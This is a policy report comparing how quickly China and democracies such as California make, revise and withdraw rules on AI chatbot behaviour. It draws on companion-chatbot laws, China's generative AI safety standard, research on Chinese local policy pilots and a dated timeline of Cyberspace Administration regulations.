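# Can democracies revise rules on AI behaviour as quickly as centralized regulators?

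## What counts as a rule on AI behaviour, and what counts as speed

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting exports of the chips needed to train models, by making companies register or seek approval before they launch a service, or by setting rules on what a finished system may say and do to its users. Rules of this last kind are recent. China brought in national rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) in August 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. In October 2025 California enacted a law on companion chatbots, which offer users sustained emotional or social interaction.

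AI products change faster than most things governments regulate, which has revived an old worry that democratic government is too slow. Parliaments consult, debate and vote, and courts can strike down the result, while an authoritarian state can issue an order. China is the usual comparison because its central internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has issued several sets of AI rules since 2022. Whether democracies can write, revise and withdraw such rules as quickly depends first on which rules one counts and how one measures speed.

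### Behavioural rules

A *behavioural rule* is a binding or quasi-binding requirement on what an AI system may, must or must not say or do to users. California's Senate Bill 243, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), contains three clear examples. The operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol against suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default display a reminder at least every three hours that it is not human and that the user should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

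China's rules on companion services, in force since 15 July 2026, include measures similar to all three. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, a duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is at risk, and a ban on content that encourages, glorifies or implies self-harm. The same article of the rules also bans content that incites subversion of state power or violates "socialist core values". Both bans are behavioural rules under the definition above, so measuring how fast a government makes such rules does not show whom they protect.

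Many duties in these two laws fall outside the definition. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which is a duty to inform officials. Chinese providers must file a safety assessment before launch and again at one million registered users, which determines whether and on what terms a service may run. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* (2023) calls the CAC's scheme for generative AI a licensing regime. Licensing and behavioural rules can overlap. If officials test a model's answers before approving it, the approval is licensing and the standard the answers must meet is behavioural. Limits on computing power are further from the definition, because they affect what a developer can build but don't govern how a finished chatbot treats a fifteen-year-old.

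### From statute to test question

The same demand can be made at several levels of the law. The highest is a statute, which a legislature passes. The next is regulations, which ministries or agencies write under an *enabling power*, a clause in a statute that lets them make or change rules without a new statute. A *code of practice* sets out detailed commitments that give firms a recognised way to show they meet a broader legal duty. A *technical standard* sets out tests, thresholds and formats. The lowest level is the individual questions that testers put to a model.

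The Chinese ban on self-harm content shows how rules descend from statutes to technical standards. The companion rules rest on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and a regulation on protecting minors online, all of which Article 1 names (Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Companion services must also meet the older rules on generative AI, which officials administer with the help of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but it is "quasi-binding" because it supports the filing process, so a provider can hardly ignore it.

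The standard lists 31 types of risk, including danger to another person's physical or mental health. Under its reference methods, a provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 20 on that risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. A second bank holds questions that ought to be refused, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. A third holds questions that ought to be answered, on subjects such as Chinese history, gender and health, and the model may refuse at most 5 per cent of them. The provider updates the question banks at least monthly and a library of at least 10,000 keywords at least weekly.

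Lower layers usually change faster because fewer people have to agree and each change settles less. A California statute involves two legislative chambers and a governor, the Chinese companion rules involve five government bodies, and the standard involves a committee, while a test question needs only the provider's staff. No official rewrites the question banks, so the weekly and monthly updates measure the companies' speed.

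China is one exception to this pattern. Its standards committee published the forerunner of GB/T 45654 in February 2024, and the national standard followed fourteen months later, in April 2025, and took effect six months after that. California's legislators took their bill from introduction to enactment in 256 days. The longer Chinese process changed few of the numbers. The 2024 text, which CSET also translated, already had the 31 risks, the 2,000 questions and the weekly and monthly updates. The 2025 standard was clearly looser on users who keep entering illegal content. The 2024 text required a provider to suspend service after three such inputs in a row or five in a day, and the 2025 drafters left the number open.

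Moving detail into lower-level rules also gives influence to whoever writes them. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, pointed out that industry has historically driven standard-setting in Europe, and that weak standards weaken the law above them. Companies shape standards in China too. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped to draft GB/T 45654, and CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard and release models so quickly.

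### Three measures of speed

*Time to first rule* is the number of days from a public trigger (an incident, an official warning or the formal start of rulemaking) to a binding rule in force. *Revision interval* is the time between successive versions of the same rule. *Time to reversal* is the time from a rule's adoption to its repeal, suspension, postponement or narrowing.

The choice of starting point can double the measured time. China's generative AI rules took effect about eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but only about four months after the CAC published a draft. The choice of end point also affects the result. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026) dates the close of consultation on the companion rules to 25 January 2026 and their adoption to 10 April. The rules took effect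 on 15 July, 96 days after adoption.

Changes to a draft do not count as revisions or reversals. Between April and July 2023 the CAC removed companies that only research or develop generative AI from the scope of its draft rules. Brookings read this as choosing innovation over bureaucratic process. It was a large concession, but no rule was yet in force. A quick reversal does not necessarily mean that a government has learned anything, so the reason for it matters as well as the date. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan cite American requirements to explain algorithmic credit decisions, which changed direction between the Trump and Biden administrations.

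None of the three measures records when chatbots start to behave differently. A provider may comply before a rule binds it, comply late, or change its product for commercial reasons. Officials often learn of these changes slowly. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will receive its first counts of crisis referrals after 1 July 2027, more than twenty months after enactment, although people injured by a violation can sue before then. In China, provincial offices of the CAC review safety assessments once a year.

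### How fast the products move

One measure of "fast enough" is how often a large provider replaces its flagship model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026), a changelog for developers, dates GPT-5.5 to 23 April. On 30 June SmarterX reported a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for about 20 organisations with government approval. The flagship of that series was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family*. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

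| Flagship | First release | Days since the previous flagship |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 (after GPT-5.2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by 30 June 2026 (preview) | at most 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 (selected customers) | at least 65 |

OpenAI's model releases from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra came 61 days apart on average. The company also withdraws old models quickly. In its release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026), it set 31 August, 179 days after GPT-5.4's release, as the date it would remove the model from its coding tool Codex for people signed in through ChatGPT.

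No government keeps pace with that. China's companion rules took effect 96 days after adoption, which is longer than any gap in the table, even without counting drafting time. The yardstick is therefore more useful for sorting rules by how soon they go out of date. A duty to remind children every three hours to take a break applies to GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 alike, but a bank of test questions may be useless against a new model within weeks, and so may a threshold that every new model passes easily. The yardstick is also rough, since the newest models reached selected customers before the general public, and a provider can change a chatbot's behaviour between releases without renaming the model.

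### The Collingridge dilemma

Speed would matter less if regulators could see harms coming. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that they generally cannot. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is plain, he argued, change has become expensive and slow. In a chatbot's first months, nobody knows what long nightly conversations do to lonely users, so any rule is partly a guess. Some years later the evidence may be good, but by then companies have built businesses on those conversations and users have grown attached to them, and both will resist new rules.

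Collingridge advised governments to favour decisions they could correct later, keep several technical options open, limit how deeply any one technology becomes entrenched, and distrust dogmatic experts. He also drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's case for openness to criticism. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many who cite the dilemma engage little with the rest of his work. Applied to AI, his advice puts less weight on the first rule and more on later revisions. A government that can rewrite a rule in six months can risk an early guess, but one that needs six years should wait unless it can guess well.

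The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, counts air pollution and civil aviation among the successes. Regulators understood how air pollution caused harm even when the technology was new, and competent operators in aviation could build in layers of precaution. Regulators have struggled where the risk depends on how people and societies respond to an innovation, or where its capabilities are diffuse and hard to define. Companion chatbots have both problems. They are easier to regulate than cars or reactors in one respect, since a company that hosts a chatbot can change it for every user with a single update.

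### The argument under test

The claim that democracies are too slow to regulate AI behaviour rests on four premises:

1. Centralized regulators put a first rule in force sooner than democracies do.
2. They revise their rules sooner.
3. They undo mistakes sooner.
4. Where a gap exists, democratic procedure causes it.

Dates are enough to settle the first three claims, at least roughly, but the claim about causes is harder to test. A democracy might be late because its legislators had other priorities, because its states and federal government disagree over who is in charge, or because companies lobbied effectively. Showing that procedure caused the delay would require comparing how democracies with different procedures handled the same harm.

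A system can be both centralized and democratic. It is centralized when few bodies must agree before a rule takes effect, and democratic when those who make the rules answer to voters and independent courts. Australia's parliament, for example, has given a single online safety regulator wide powers to make rules and kept the right to take them back. The United States, also a democracy, spreads AI questions across agencies for consumer credit, fair trade and equal employment.

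China's regulation of AI is less centralized than the comparison suggests. In 2023, Brookings described the CAC as a lone regulator with full power over AI, but by 2026 the rules on AI companions needed the signatures of five bodies, including the planning commission and the ministries responsible for industry and police. Two weeks after the rules took effect, Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the institute listed first among the drafters of GB/T 45654, called for stronger coordination between agencies, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). His call suggests that coordination was lacking, and ministries with overlapping responsibilities tend to compete for authority. Local governments also pilot many policies before Beijing decides whether to adopt them nationally.

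### Who holds which position

Chinese writers who argue for speed mostly argue for small rules. Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, praises a "small, fast and targeted" approach in which regulators step in when a particular use of AI starts to cause visible trouble. Zhang Linghan is a law professor in Beijing and one of the main drafters of GB/T 45654, so this is partly a participant's account. The examples, which run from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to companion services in 2026, are good evidence that regulators can write first rules quickly but poor evidence that they can revise them quickly, because each regulation covers a new subject rather than updating an earlier one.

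In Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu, who heads an AI governance centre in Shanghai, recommends "moving fast in small steps" and cites the EU's AI Act as a warning because it will be extremely difficult to adjust later. Yao is criticizing single comprehensive statutes, which a one-party state could also pass and a democracy could avoid. In the same interview, Yao notes that China's own generative AI rules are nearly three years old and says it is worth discussing whether their filing system needs reform.

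Western writers have worried about delay since at least 2023, when Brookings observed that China had a working framework while Europe, Britain and the United States were "still thinking about it", and urged them to learn from it. Lorna Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, a 2026 essay by a public policy student at Oxford, reports that some strategists speak of a "democracy speed gap", and calls the choice between speed and democracy a false one. She proposes that elected representatives set broad limits and that expert bodies decide quickly within them, subject to audit. But her main example is a Pentagon order to put new AI models into military use within 30 days of release. That order concerns how fast a government adopts AI, and a government could adopt AI quickly without writing any rules for chatbots.

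O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan argue that some Chinese requirements are so vague that they shift power from companies to regulators, who can then demand whatever changes they wish. The ban on "excessively catering to users" in the 2026 companion rules may be another example. Officials can change how strictly they apply that phrase without issuing a new version, so measuring speed by publication dates will miss some of China's revisions, and companies and users will have no new text to challenge.

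## How China tests policies locally before applying them nationally

China is known for flexible government largely because of its policy pilots. In a pilot (*shidian*), officials try a policy in selected localities, called experimental points, before the central government decides whether to apply it nationwide. Since the 1980s, they have tested carbon trading, farm insurance and business licensing this way. A government that tried its chatbot rules in three cities first could correct mistakes before the rules affected the rest of the country.

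China has mostly not tested its AI rules locally first. It has regulated chatbots through provisional rules, which apply nationwide at once and are labelled "interim" or "trial" because a later version may replace them. Research on local pilots is still the best evidence of how Chinese officials learn from experience, and it is less favourable than China's reputation for policy testing.

### Experimentation under hierarchy

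The standard account of the method is *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008), political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's study of how China reorganised its state-owned enterprises. Local officials may try out policies, but the central government keeps final control.

The process usually starts with a local official who has a pressing problem or a career to advance. In 2013 Zhou Zhitong, who ran the commerce bureau in the southern city of Foshan, advertised government jobs for foreigners, hoping they would bring in foreign investment. No Chinese local government had done this before. The bureau did not ask the city for approval and money until three months after the advertisement appeared, according to Heffer and Schubert's *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023).

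The official then needs a patron. *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (Heilmann, 2009) argues that a local trial's survival depends on senior support, because senior leaders can protect the innovator, stop the trial or recommend it to other places. Heilmann quotes a peasant who said of rural health care that with no push from the top, "the base simply falls apart". Officials who act without permission look for justification in leaders' speeches and development plans.

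A trial that wins support becomes a model. In 2014 the Ministry of Commerce declared Foshan an example, and officials from Guangzhou and Huizhou came to learn from it. Chinese officials describe this kind of spread as going "from point to surface". In larger reforms, the central government organises the spread. A ministry publishes guidelines and usually picks provinces, and the provinces pick cities or counties, which each write their own action plan. Later waves add more sites. If the results satisfy the central government, it issues a national policy, which may later become law.

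Local trials have no deadline, and they can be a way to put off a decision. Work on a national bankruptcy law began in 1983, but the law did not take effect until 2007 because defenders of state enterprises would allow only small local trials, according to the Tokyo Foundation. Heilmann argues, however, that slow experimentation changed how managers and officials thought, which prepared them for the larger reforms forced by the Asian financial crisis and the negotiations to join the World Trade Organization.

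Heilmann distinguished three forms of officially approved experiment, which Yasuda summarises in *Explaining Policy Failure in China*:

- *Experimental regulation*: a ministry issues a provisional rule.
- *Experimental points*: selected localities or organisations try a new policy in one field.
- *Experimental zones*: a whole area, such as the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone, gets wide discretion to try many policies together.

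The important difference for a regulator in a hurry is that a provisional rule can cover everyone from the first day, while experimental points and zones leave the rest of the country as it was. Testing a rule in only part of the country limits the damage and gives officials something to compare the results with.

Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, found that local testing succeeded where political elites could benefit from new private and foreign business. It largely failed to deliver social goods, which needed active supervision by the public and strict enforcement from the centre. Protecting teenagers from chatbots looks more like a social good.

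### What 633 pilots show

Heilmann built the account from particular reforms. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, tried to count all of them. The two economists collected 19,812 government documents, issued between 1980 and 2020, that contain the Chinese terms for experimental points or experimental zones. They sorted these into 633 experiments launched by 98 central ministries and commissions. An experiment lasted 2.25 years on average and went through more than two rounds. Leaving aside about 104 that were still running, 53.9 per cent became national policy and 46.1 per cent did not. Four of their examples show how much the route varies:

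| Pilot | Years | Sites | Waves | Became national policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions trading | 2011–2021 | 5 cities and 2 provinces | 1 | Yes |
| Separating permits from business licences | 2015–2018 | 24 prefectures | 3 | Yes |
| Agricultural catastrophe insurance | 2017–2021 | 14 provinces | 2 | No |
| More financial power for counties | 2002–2015 | 1,246 counties | More than 10 | No |

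The 2.25-year average counts only the time after the central government takes up an experiment. Promising local ideas typically reach that stage a year or two after the first local trial, so the whole process takes roughly three or four years. OpenAI would release about thirteen flagship models during an average central pilot if it kept to its 2026 pace of one about every 61 days.

Some pilots were never meant to settle whether a policy was a good idea. In 30.7 per cent of the experiments, the centre had laid out a detailed timetable for national roll-out before the trial began. Of these, 62.0 per cent became national policy, against 36.2 per cent of the rest. (These two shares apparently count unfinished trials as well, which is why they do not average out to 53.9 per cent.)

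#### Are the test sites like the rest of the country?

A pilot is informative about the country only if the test sites resemble it. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, accepts this and calls a balanced distribution of sites the most important criterion for choosing them. Wang and Yang tested whether ministries followed it. For each experiment, they took the places that joined and the places that did not, and compared their GDP per head in the year before the trial. Where the trial ran in counties or prefectures (the level of government between province and county), they compared only places within the same province. They then calculated

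t = (Y₁ − Y₀) / √(S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀)

Here Y₁ and Y₀ are average GDP per head in the participating and non-participating places, S₁² and S₀² are the variances within each group, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of places. The formula divides the income gap by its standard error, which measures how large a gap chance alone would tend to produce. A value near zero means that the sites had similar incomes to other places, and a large positive value means that they were richer by more than chance would usually produce. About a quarter of the experiments had a single site, too few for the formula, so Wang and Yang pooled each of these with four other single-site experiments chosen at random.

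In China, 80.7 per cent of policy experiments ran in richer places, and 50.5 per cent failed a test for random site selection at the 10 per cent level. If ministries had drawn sites by lot, roughly half of the experiments would have run in richer places and about one in ten would have failed the test.

This bias could be reasonable if wealthy cities are better at running complicated trials, but it was slightly stronger in simple trials run by a single ministry (an average t-statistic of 2.84) than in trials that needed several ministries (2.65). It was also stronger when the central government had not set a timetable in advance (2.95, against 2.12 when it had), and those were the trials from which it had most to learn.

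Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the bias to politics. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22.3 per cent higher chance of promotion, and ambitious ones joined more trials. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry ran 28.8 per cent more experiments there.

Local governments also tried harder during a trial than afterwards. They spent almost 5 per cent more in the policy area while an experiment ran, and more still where the leader could win a promotion. Wang and Yang found no such increase in non-test areas when the same policies went national.

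#### Why the centre learns the wrong lesson

This would matter little if officials in Beijing allowed for it when they judged the results, but Wang and Yang found that they credited policies with results that came from extra money and local leaders' ambition. A county's income from converting farmland for development depends partly on its terrain and on national interest rates, neither of which has anything to do with the merits of a pilot. When these factors doubled a test county's land revenue in a year, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. Changes of local leader had a similar effect. When the new leader had clearly more to gain from promotion than the predecessor (by one standard deviation on Wang and Yang's index), the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points.

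As a result, the policies' effect on local economic growth was 74 per cent smaller in places that had not taken part in the tests. This figure covers only growth, which would be a poor measure of a rule on self-harm content.

The county finance reform let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the prefectures. The early sites were richer counties, which gained from the reform, but poorer counties did worse under it. Wang and Yang project that nationwide the gains and losses would have cancelled out, and the reform never became national policy. Whether or not officials noticed the pattern, a decade of further trial waves gave them the chance to, while a regulator who stopped after the first two years would have seen only the gains.

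Wang and Yang (2025) kept all three findings in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*: pilot sites are skewed towards favourable places, officials put effort into pilots that they do not repeat nationally, and the central government misreads the results. They do not estimate whether China would have done better without pilots, and a biased test may still be better than none.

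Pilots also tend to end without an announcement. The central government formally cancels few failed experiments, and officials just stop adding sites. This limits embarrassment, but it usually leaves a failed pilot with no date of repeal. As a result, researchers often cannot calculate time to reversal for Chinese pilots, the measure on which a trial-and-error system ought to do best.

### The turn to central control after 2013

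Local experimentation in China goes beyond the pilots that the central government has taken up. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, used 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports to identify 115,679 distinct policies from 2004 to 2020 and trace where each first appeared. Of the policies that local governments were carrying out, 82 per cent had begun as local initiatives. About three-quarters of those spread from one local government to another without any explicit action by the central government.

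In a summary of the study, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that adoption of a policy fell by about 40 per cent immediately after the official who created it left the post. They also report that cities were less likely to copy one another when their leaders were competing for the same promotions, and give the example of car licence plates, which Shanghai auctions and Beijing hands out by lottery.

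After 2013, the first full year of Xi Jinping's leadership, policy came increasingly from the top. The share of top-down policies in local portfolios rose by 40 per cent in the working paper's estimate and by about 30 per cent in the later summary. The average central directive spread to nearly three times as many prefectures as before, and local governments became twice as likely to copy central wording outright. Career incentives also changed. Before 2013, officials who were one standard deviation more innovative than average were about 8 per cent more likely to be promoted. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials who promptly complied with central orders gained a similar one.

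Central orders now reach more places sooner, but Luo and colleagues found that top-down industrial policy measures were 18 to 22 per cent less well matched to local industries and private investment. For example, central mandates put wind farms in provinces with little wind. Luo and colleagues estimate the losses at ¥400 billion in output, ¥32 billion in exports and around 750 patents annually, and conclude that the costs of centralization exceed its benefits by more than four to one.

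That ratio does not apply to chatbots, because wind varies by province, while a ban on encouraging self-harm suits Gansu as well as Guangdong. In AI, centralization may instead reduce the variety of rules. If every locality copies the same text, officials never see what effect a different rule would have had.

#### Did experimentation decline?

Heffer and Schubert dispute that local experimentation shrank under Xi. They examined more than 3,000 regulations that ten city governments issued between 2010 and 2019. The share that authorised, called for or built on experiments dipped in every city at some point between 2012 and 2014, recovered by 2016, and rose over the decade in all but one. They argue that experimenting used to be a choice and has become an obligation. Since 2015 the Party has punished officials for "inaction", and a 2019 notice on evaluating officials ruled out promotion for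 those who show too little entrepreneurial spirit. Heffer and Schubert call this "experimentation under pressure". They studied two cities closely, Foshan and Ganzhou, and acknowledge that two cases cannot support large claims.

*Institutionalized trial and error* (Liu and Huang, 2025) describes how China's rural experimental zones, which began in 1987, became more formal. In the early years, local leaders won zone status partly by lobbying. For example, officials from Huaihua, in Hunan province, pressed their case during a state councillor's inspection tour in 1990. Since 2010, the agriculture ministry has run the zones through formal procedures and a hierarchy of offices. Liu and Huang count 226 projects between 2010 and 2019, of which 144 directly affected national or provincial legislation.

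The two sides measure different things, so both can be largely right. Wang and Yang counted new experiments launched by the central government. The number peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Heffer and Schubert counted references to experiments in city regulations, and officials under orders to innovate have good reason to use the word "pilot" whether or not they are testing anything. Most likely, local officials kept experimenting while the central government increasingly decided what they tested. All of these figures end by 2020, before China had written any national rules for chatbots.

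Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, argue that under Xi the centre first issues a general document. Local governments then write detailed policies for their areas that follow the centre's direction, and the centre uses their feedback to revise its own rules. They base this on a programme to promote business start-ups in the provinces of Fujian and Guangdong. Local governments have less discretion than in Heilmann's model, but the centre can act without waiting for a local idea to reach it.

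### Which form China has used for AI

China's main rules on chatbots are experimental regulation, the first of Heilmann's forms. Both the 2023 rules on generative AI and the 2026 rules on AI companions are "interim measures". The generative AI rules took effect about eight and a half months after the release of ChatGPT, which left little time for a conventional pilot, since the average pilot takes more than three times as long.

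Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted regulations to promote the AI industry in the autumn of 2022. Shenzhen's allows companies to test and pilot low-risk AI products before national or local standards exist for them, and Shanghai's requires a compliance review for products on a high-risk list. But China's national rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since March of that year, so neither city's law could have been a trial of those rules. Both laws are mainly about building an industry, and neither tested anything as specific as when a chatbot must interrupt a long conversation or refer a user for help.

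The AI pilot zones resemble Heilmann's model more in form than in content. The Ministry of Science and Technology began naming "new-generation AI innovation and development" zones in 2019, starting with Beijing. It asked them to try out policies, run social experiments on the effects of AI, demonstrate the technology and invest in infrastructure. In 2021 the CAC and seven other bodies chose 92 bases for experiments in "intelligent social governance", covering fields such as city management, schools and care for the elderly. These programmes mostly concern how institutions use AI. They may well have taught officials something about how people respond to it, but they did not test alternative rules on what a commercial chatbot may say.

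In November 2023 four Chinese ministries launched a pilot of market access and road use for automated vehicles, and in June 2024 they selected nine groups of carmakers and fleet operators to take part. Because a car drives on particular streets, a city can test a rule for it without affecting people elsewhere. Pilots in a few cities, the kind Chinese officials know best, suit chatbots poorly because the same servers answer users in every province. If Shenzhen alone required a break reminder, a provider would have to work out which users were in Shenzhen or change the product for everyone. The second option would turn the local trial into a national rule without any decision in Beijing. A province could still test how it handles complaints or inspects companies, and a provider can give different versions of a chatbot to different groups of users.

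### What the pilot studies can show about provisional rules

Wang and Yang's averages cannot be applied to China's AI rules. Their sample contains only documents that use the terms for experimental points or zones, so it leaves out a ministry's interim rule that covers the whole country. An adoption rate of 53.9 per cent also does not apply to a rule that was national from the start. A provisional national rule has no test sites, so it avoids the bias towards rich ones, but it also leaves no untreated places for comparison. If fewer teenagers harm themselves after July 2026, officials will struggle to tell whether the companion rules helped.

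The finding that officials exaggerate a policy's success when they gain from it, and that the centre does not fully correct for this, may carry over to AI regulation. The favourable test site might then be a company instead of a county. Baidu and Alibaba have large legal departments and staff on the standards committee, so their smooth compliance would show little about whether a start-up with ten employees could comply. This is a conjecture, since nobody has run Wang and Yang's tests on AI rules.

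Yasuda's study offers more direct evidence because it covers the provisional rules of China's financial regulators. Between 2013 and 2019, Yasuda conducted more than 200 interviews with regulators and market participants in aviation, finance and food safety, three fields where experiments had once worked well. In finance, several central ministries issued interim trial rules. While the ministries shared clear goals, their rules formed a recognisable programme. As the goals became less clear, the rules began to conflict, and regulators could no longer tell which trials had failed. Competition between ministries also led them to expand small trials nationwide too early. In aviation, which had a single agency, officials struggled instead to come up with new options to test.

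China's chatbot rules resemble the financial arrangement more than the aviation one. The CAC leads, but it issued the 2023 generative AI rules with six other bodies and the companion rules with four others. Yasuda developed the theory from these three fields and warns that it may not hold far beyond them. But the conditions that caused the trouble in finance also exist here. Several ministries have a stake, and the government wants both a thriving AI industry and chatbots that do not lead users into dependence or dissent.

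## How China writes and updates its rules on AI output

Between 2021 and 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other ministries issued four national regulations on what automated systems show to users. They cover recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (machine-made text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes), generative AI, and the labelling of AI-made content. Each applied nationwide as soon as it took effect, so the time from public draft to binding rule shows how fast the central government can act without local trials.

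### Four regulations and their dates

| Subject | Draft | Adopted | In force | Days, draft to adoption | Days, adoption to force | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 126 | 60 | 186 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 301 | 46 | 347 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 90 | 36 | 126 |
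| Labelling of AI content | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 174 | 178 | 352 |

The adoption date here is the date on the final text. The CAC sometimes publishes a text a few days after that date, as it did when it published the labelling rules on 14 March 2025. The draft date for the algorithm rules comes from Digital Policy Alert, and the draft date for the labelling rules comes from the law firm CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling*.

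The four regulations took an average of 253 days to go from draft to taking effect, with no trend towards faster rulemaking. The generative AI rules took half that time, so treating them as typical would overestimate China's usual pace by a factor of two.

The CAC took an average of 173 days to adopt a rule after publishing the draft, compared with the 256 days California's legislators took to pass their companion chatbot law. The real gap is probably smaller, because a Californian bill becomes public when a legislator introduces it, while the CAC publishes a draft only after officials have worked on it in private. Outsiders don't know how long that private work takes.

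### Who writes the rules

The CAC writes a draft and asks for public comments. The comment period lasted about a month for both the algorithm and the deep synthesis rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services* dates the deep synthesis consultation from 28 January to 28 February 2022. A meeting of the CAC then approves the text, the other ministries agree to it, and they issue it together. They do this without a legislative vote, and courts cannot strike the text down.

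Other ministries also help shape the rules. The CAC drafted the algorithm rules alone, but the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator joined it in issuing the final version. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation from a Stanford University project, lists what changed during the consultation. The final text added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour, which probably came from the market regulator. It also added protections for elderly users and a ban on algorithmic fake news. However, users lost one protection when the drafters removed a sentence that barred "discriminatory or biased user tags".

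Three bodies issued the deep synthesis rules, seven the generative AI rules and four the labelling rules. The regulation issued by the most bodies was also the quickest, so the number of agencies does not by itself explain the delays. Four cases are too few to show what caused them.

### What "interim" means in law

The CAC added the word "interim" (*zanxing*) to the title of its generative AI regulation between the April 2023 draft and the final version in July. The regulation is still binding on providers, who had to comply from 15 August 2023. Officials can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation.

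Although the regulation is called "interim", it has no expiry clause or review date, so officials can leave it in place as long as they like. *Full steam ahead* (2023), a note by the London law firm Slaughter and May, took the word as a hint that the CAC might update the text. By December 2026 the rules had been in force for more than three years and three months, a year longer than the average central pilot.

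The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would have little trouble replacing the regulations on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. These are departmental rules, which ministries issue under existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. If the CAC and its co-signing ministries agreed on a new version, they could issue it without going to the legislature.

### Filing and security assessment

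No company can directly check whether its product upholds "socialist core values". Chinese officials enforce such requirements mainly by making companies submit documents about their systems.

The algorithm rules set up the register in 2022. It covers services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", meaning they could shape public opinion or help people to organise. Providers must file their name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and other details within ten working days of launch. If the documents are complete, the CAC or its provincial office must accept the filing within 30 working days and issue a number, which the company displays on its website or app. A company that fails to file and then refuses to correct this faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about US$14,000), which is trivial for a large platform.

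For generative AI, this procedure became more like a permit than a register that companies join after launch. The 2023 rules require services of the same type to go through a security assessment as well as algorithm filing. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that companies had to register their models and test them extensively before release. He reports that some waited several months for approval, while others looked at the requirements and moved into industrial uses of AI instead. Algorithm filing is allowed only 30 working days, so the safety review of the models probably caused the longer waits.

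### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC made large changes to the generative AI rules in 90 days. The April column below follows DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The July column draws on Slaughter and May and on *China*, a note by the Library of Congress' legal staff.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
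| Real names | Providers must require users to give their real identity | Sentence removed; providers sign service agreements with registered users |
| Training data | Providers answer for the legality of the sources and must be able to ensure that the data are true and accurate | Providers take "effective measures" to improve the quality of the data |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take "effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability |
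| Prohibited output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | No time limit |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for grave cases or refusal to correct | No fine in the text, though other laws still allow fines |
| Security assessment | All services to the public | Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Services from abroad | No specific article | CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against illegal services |

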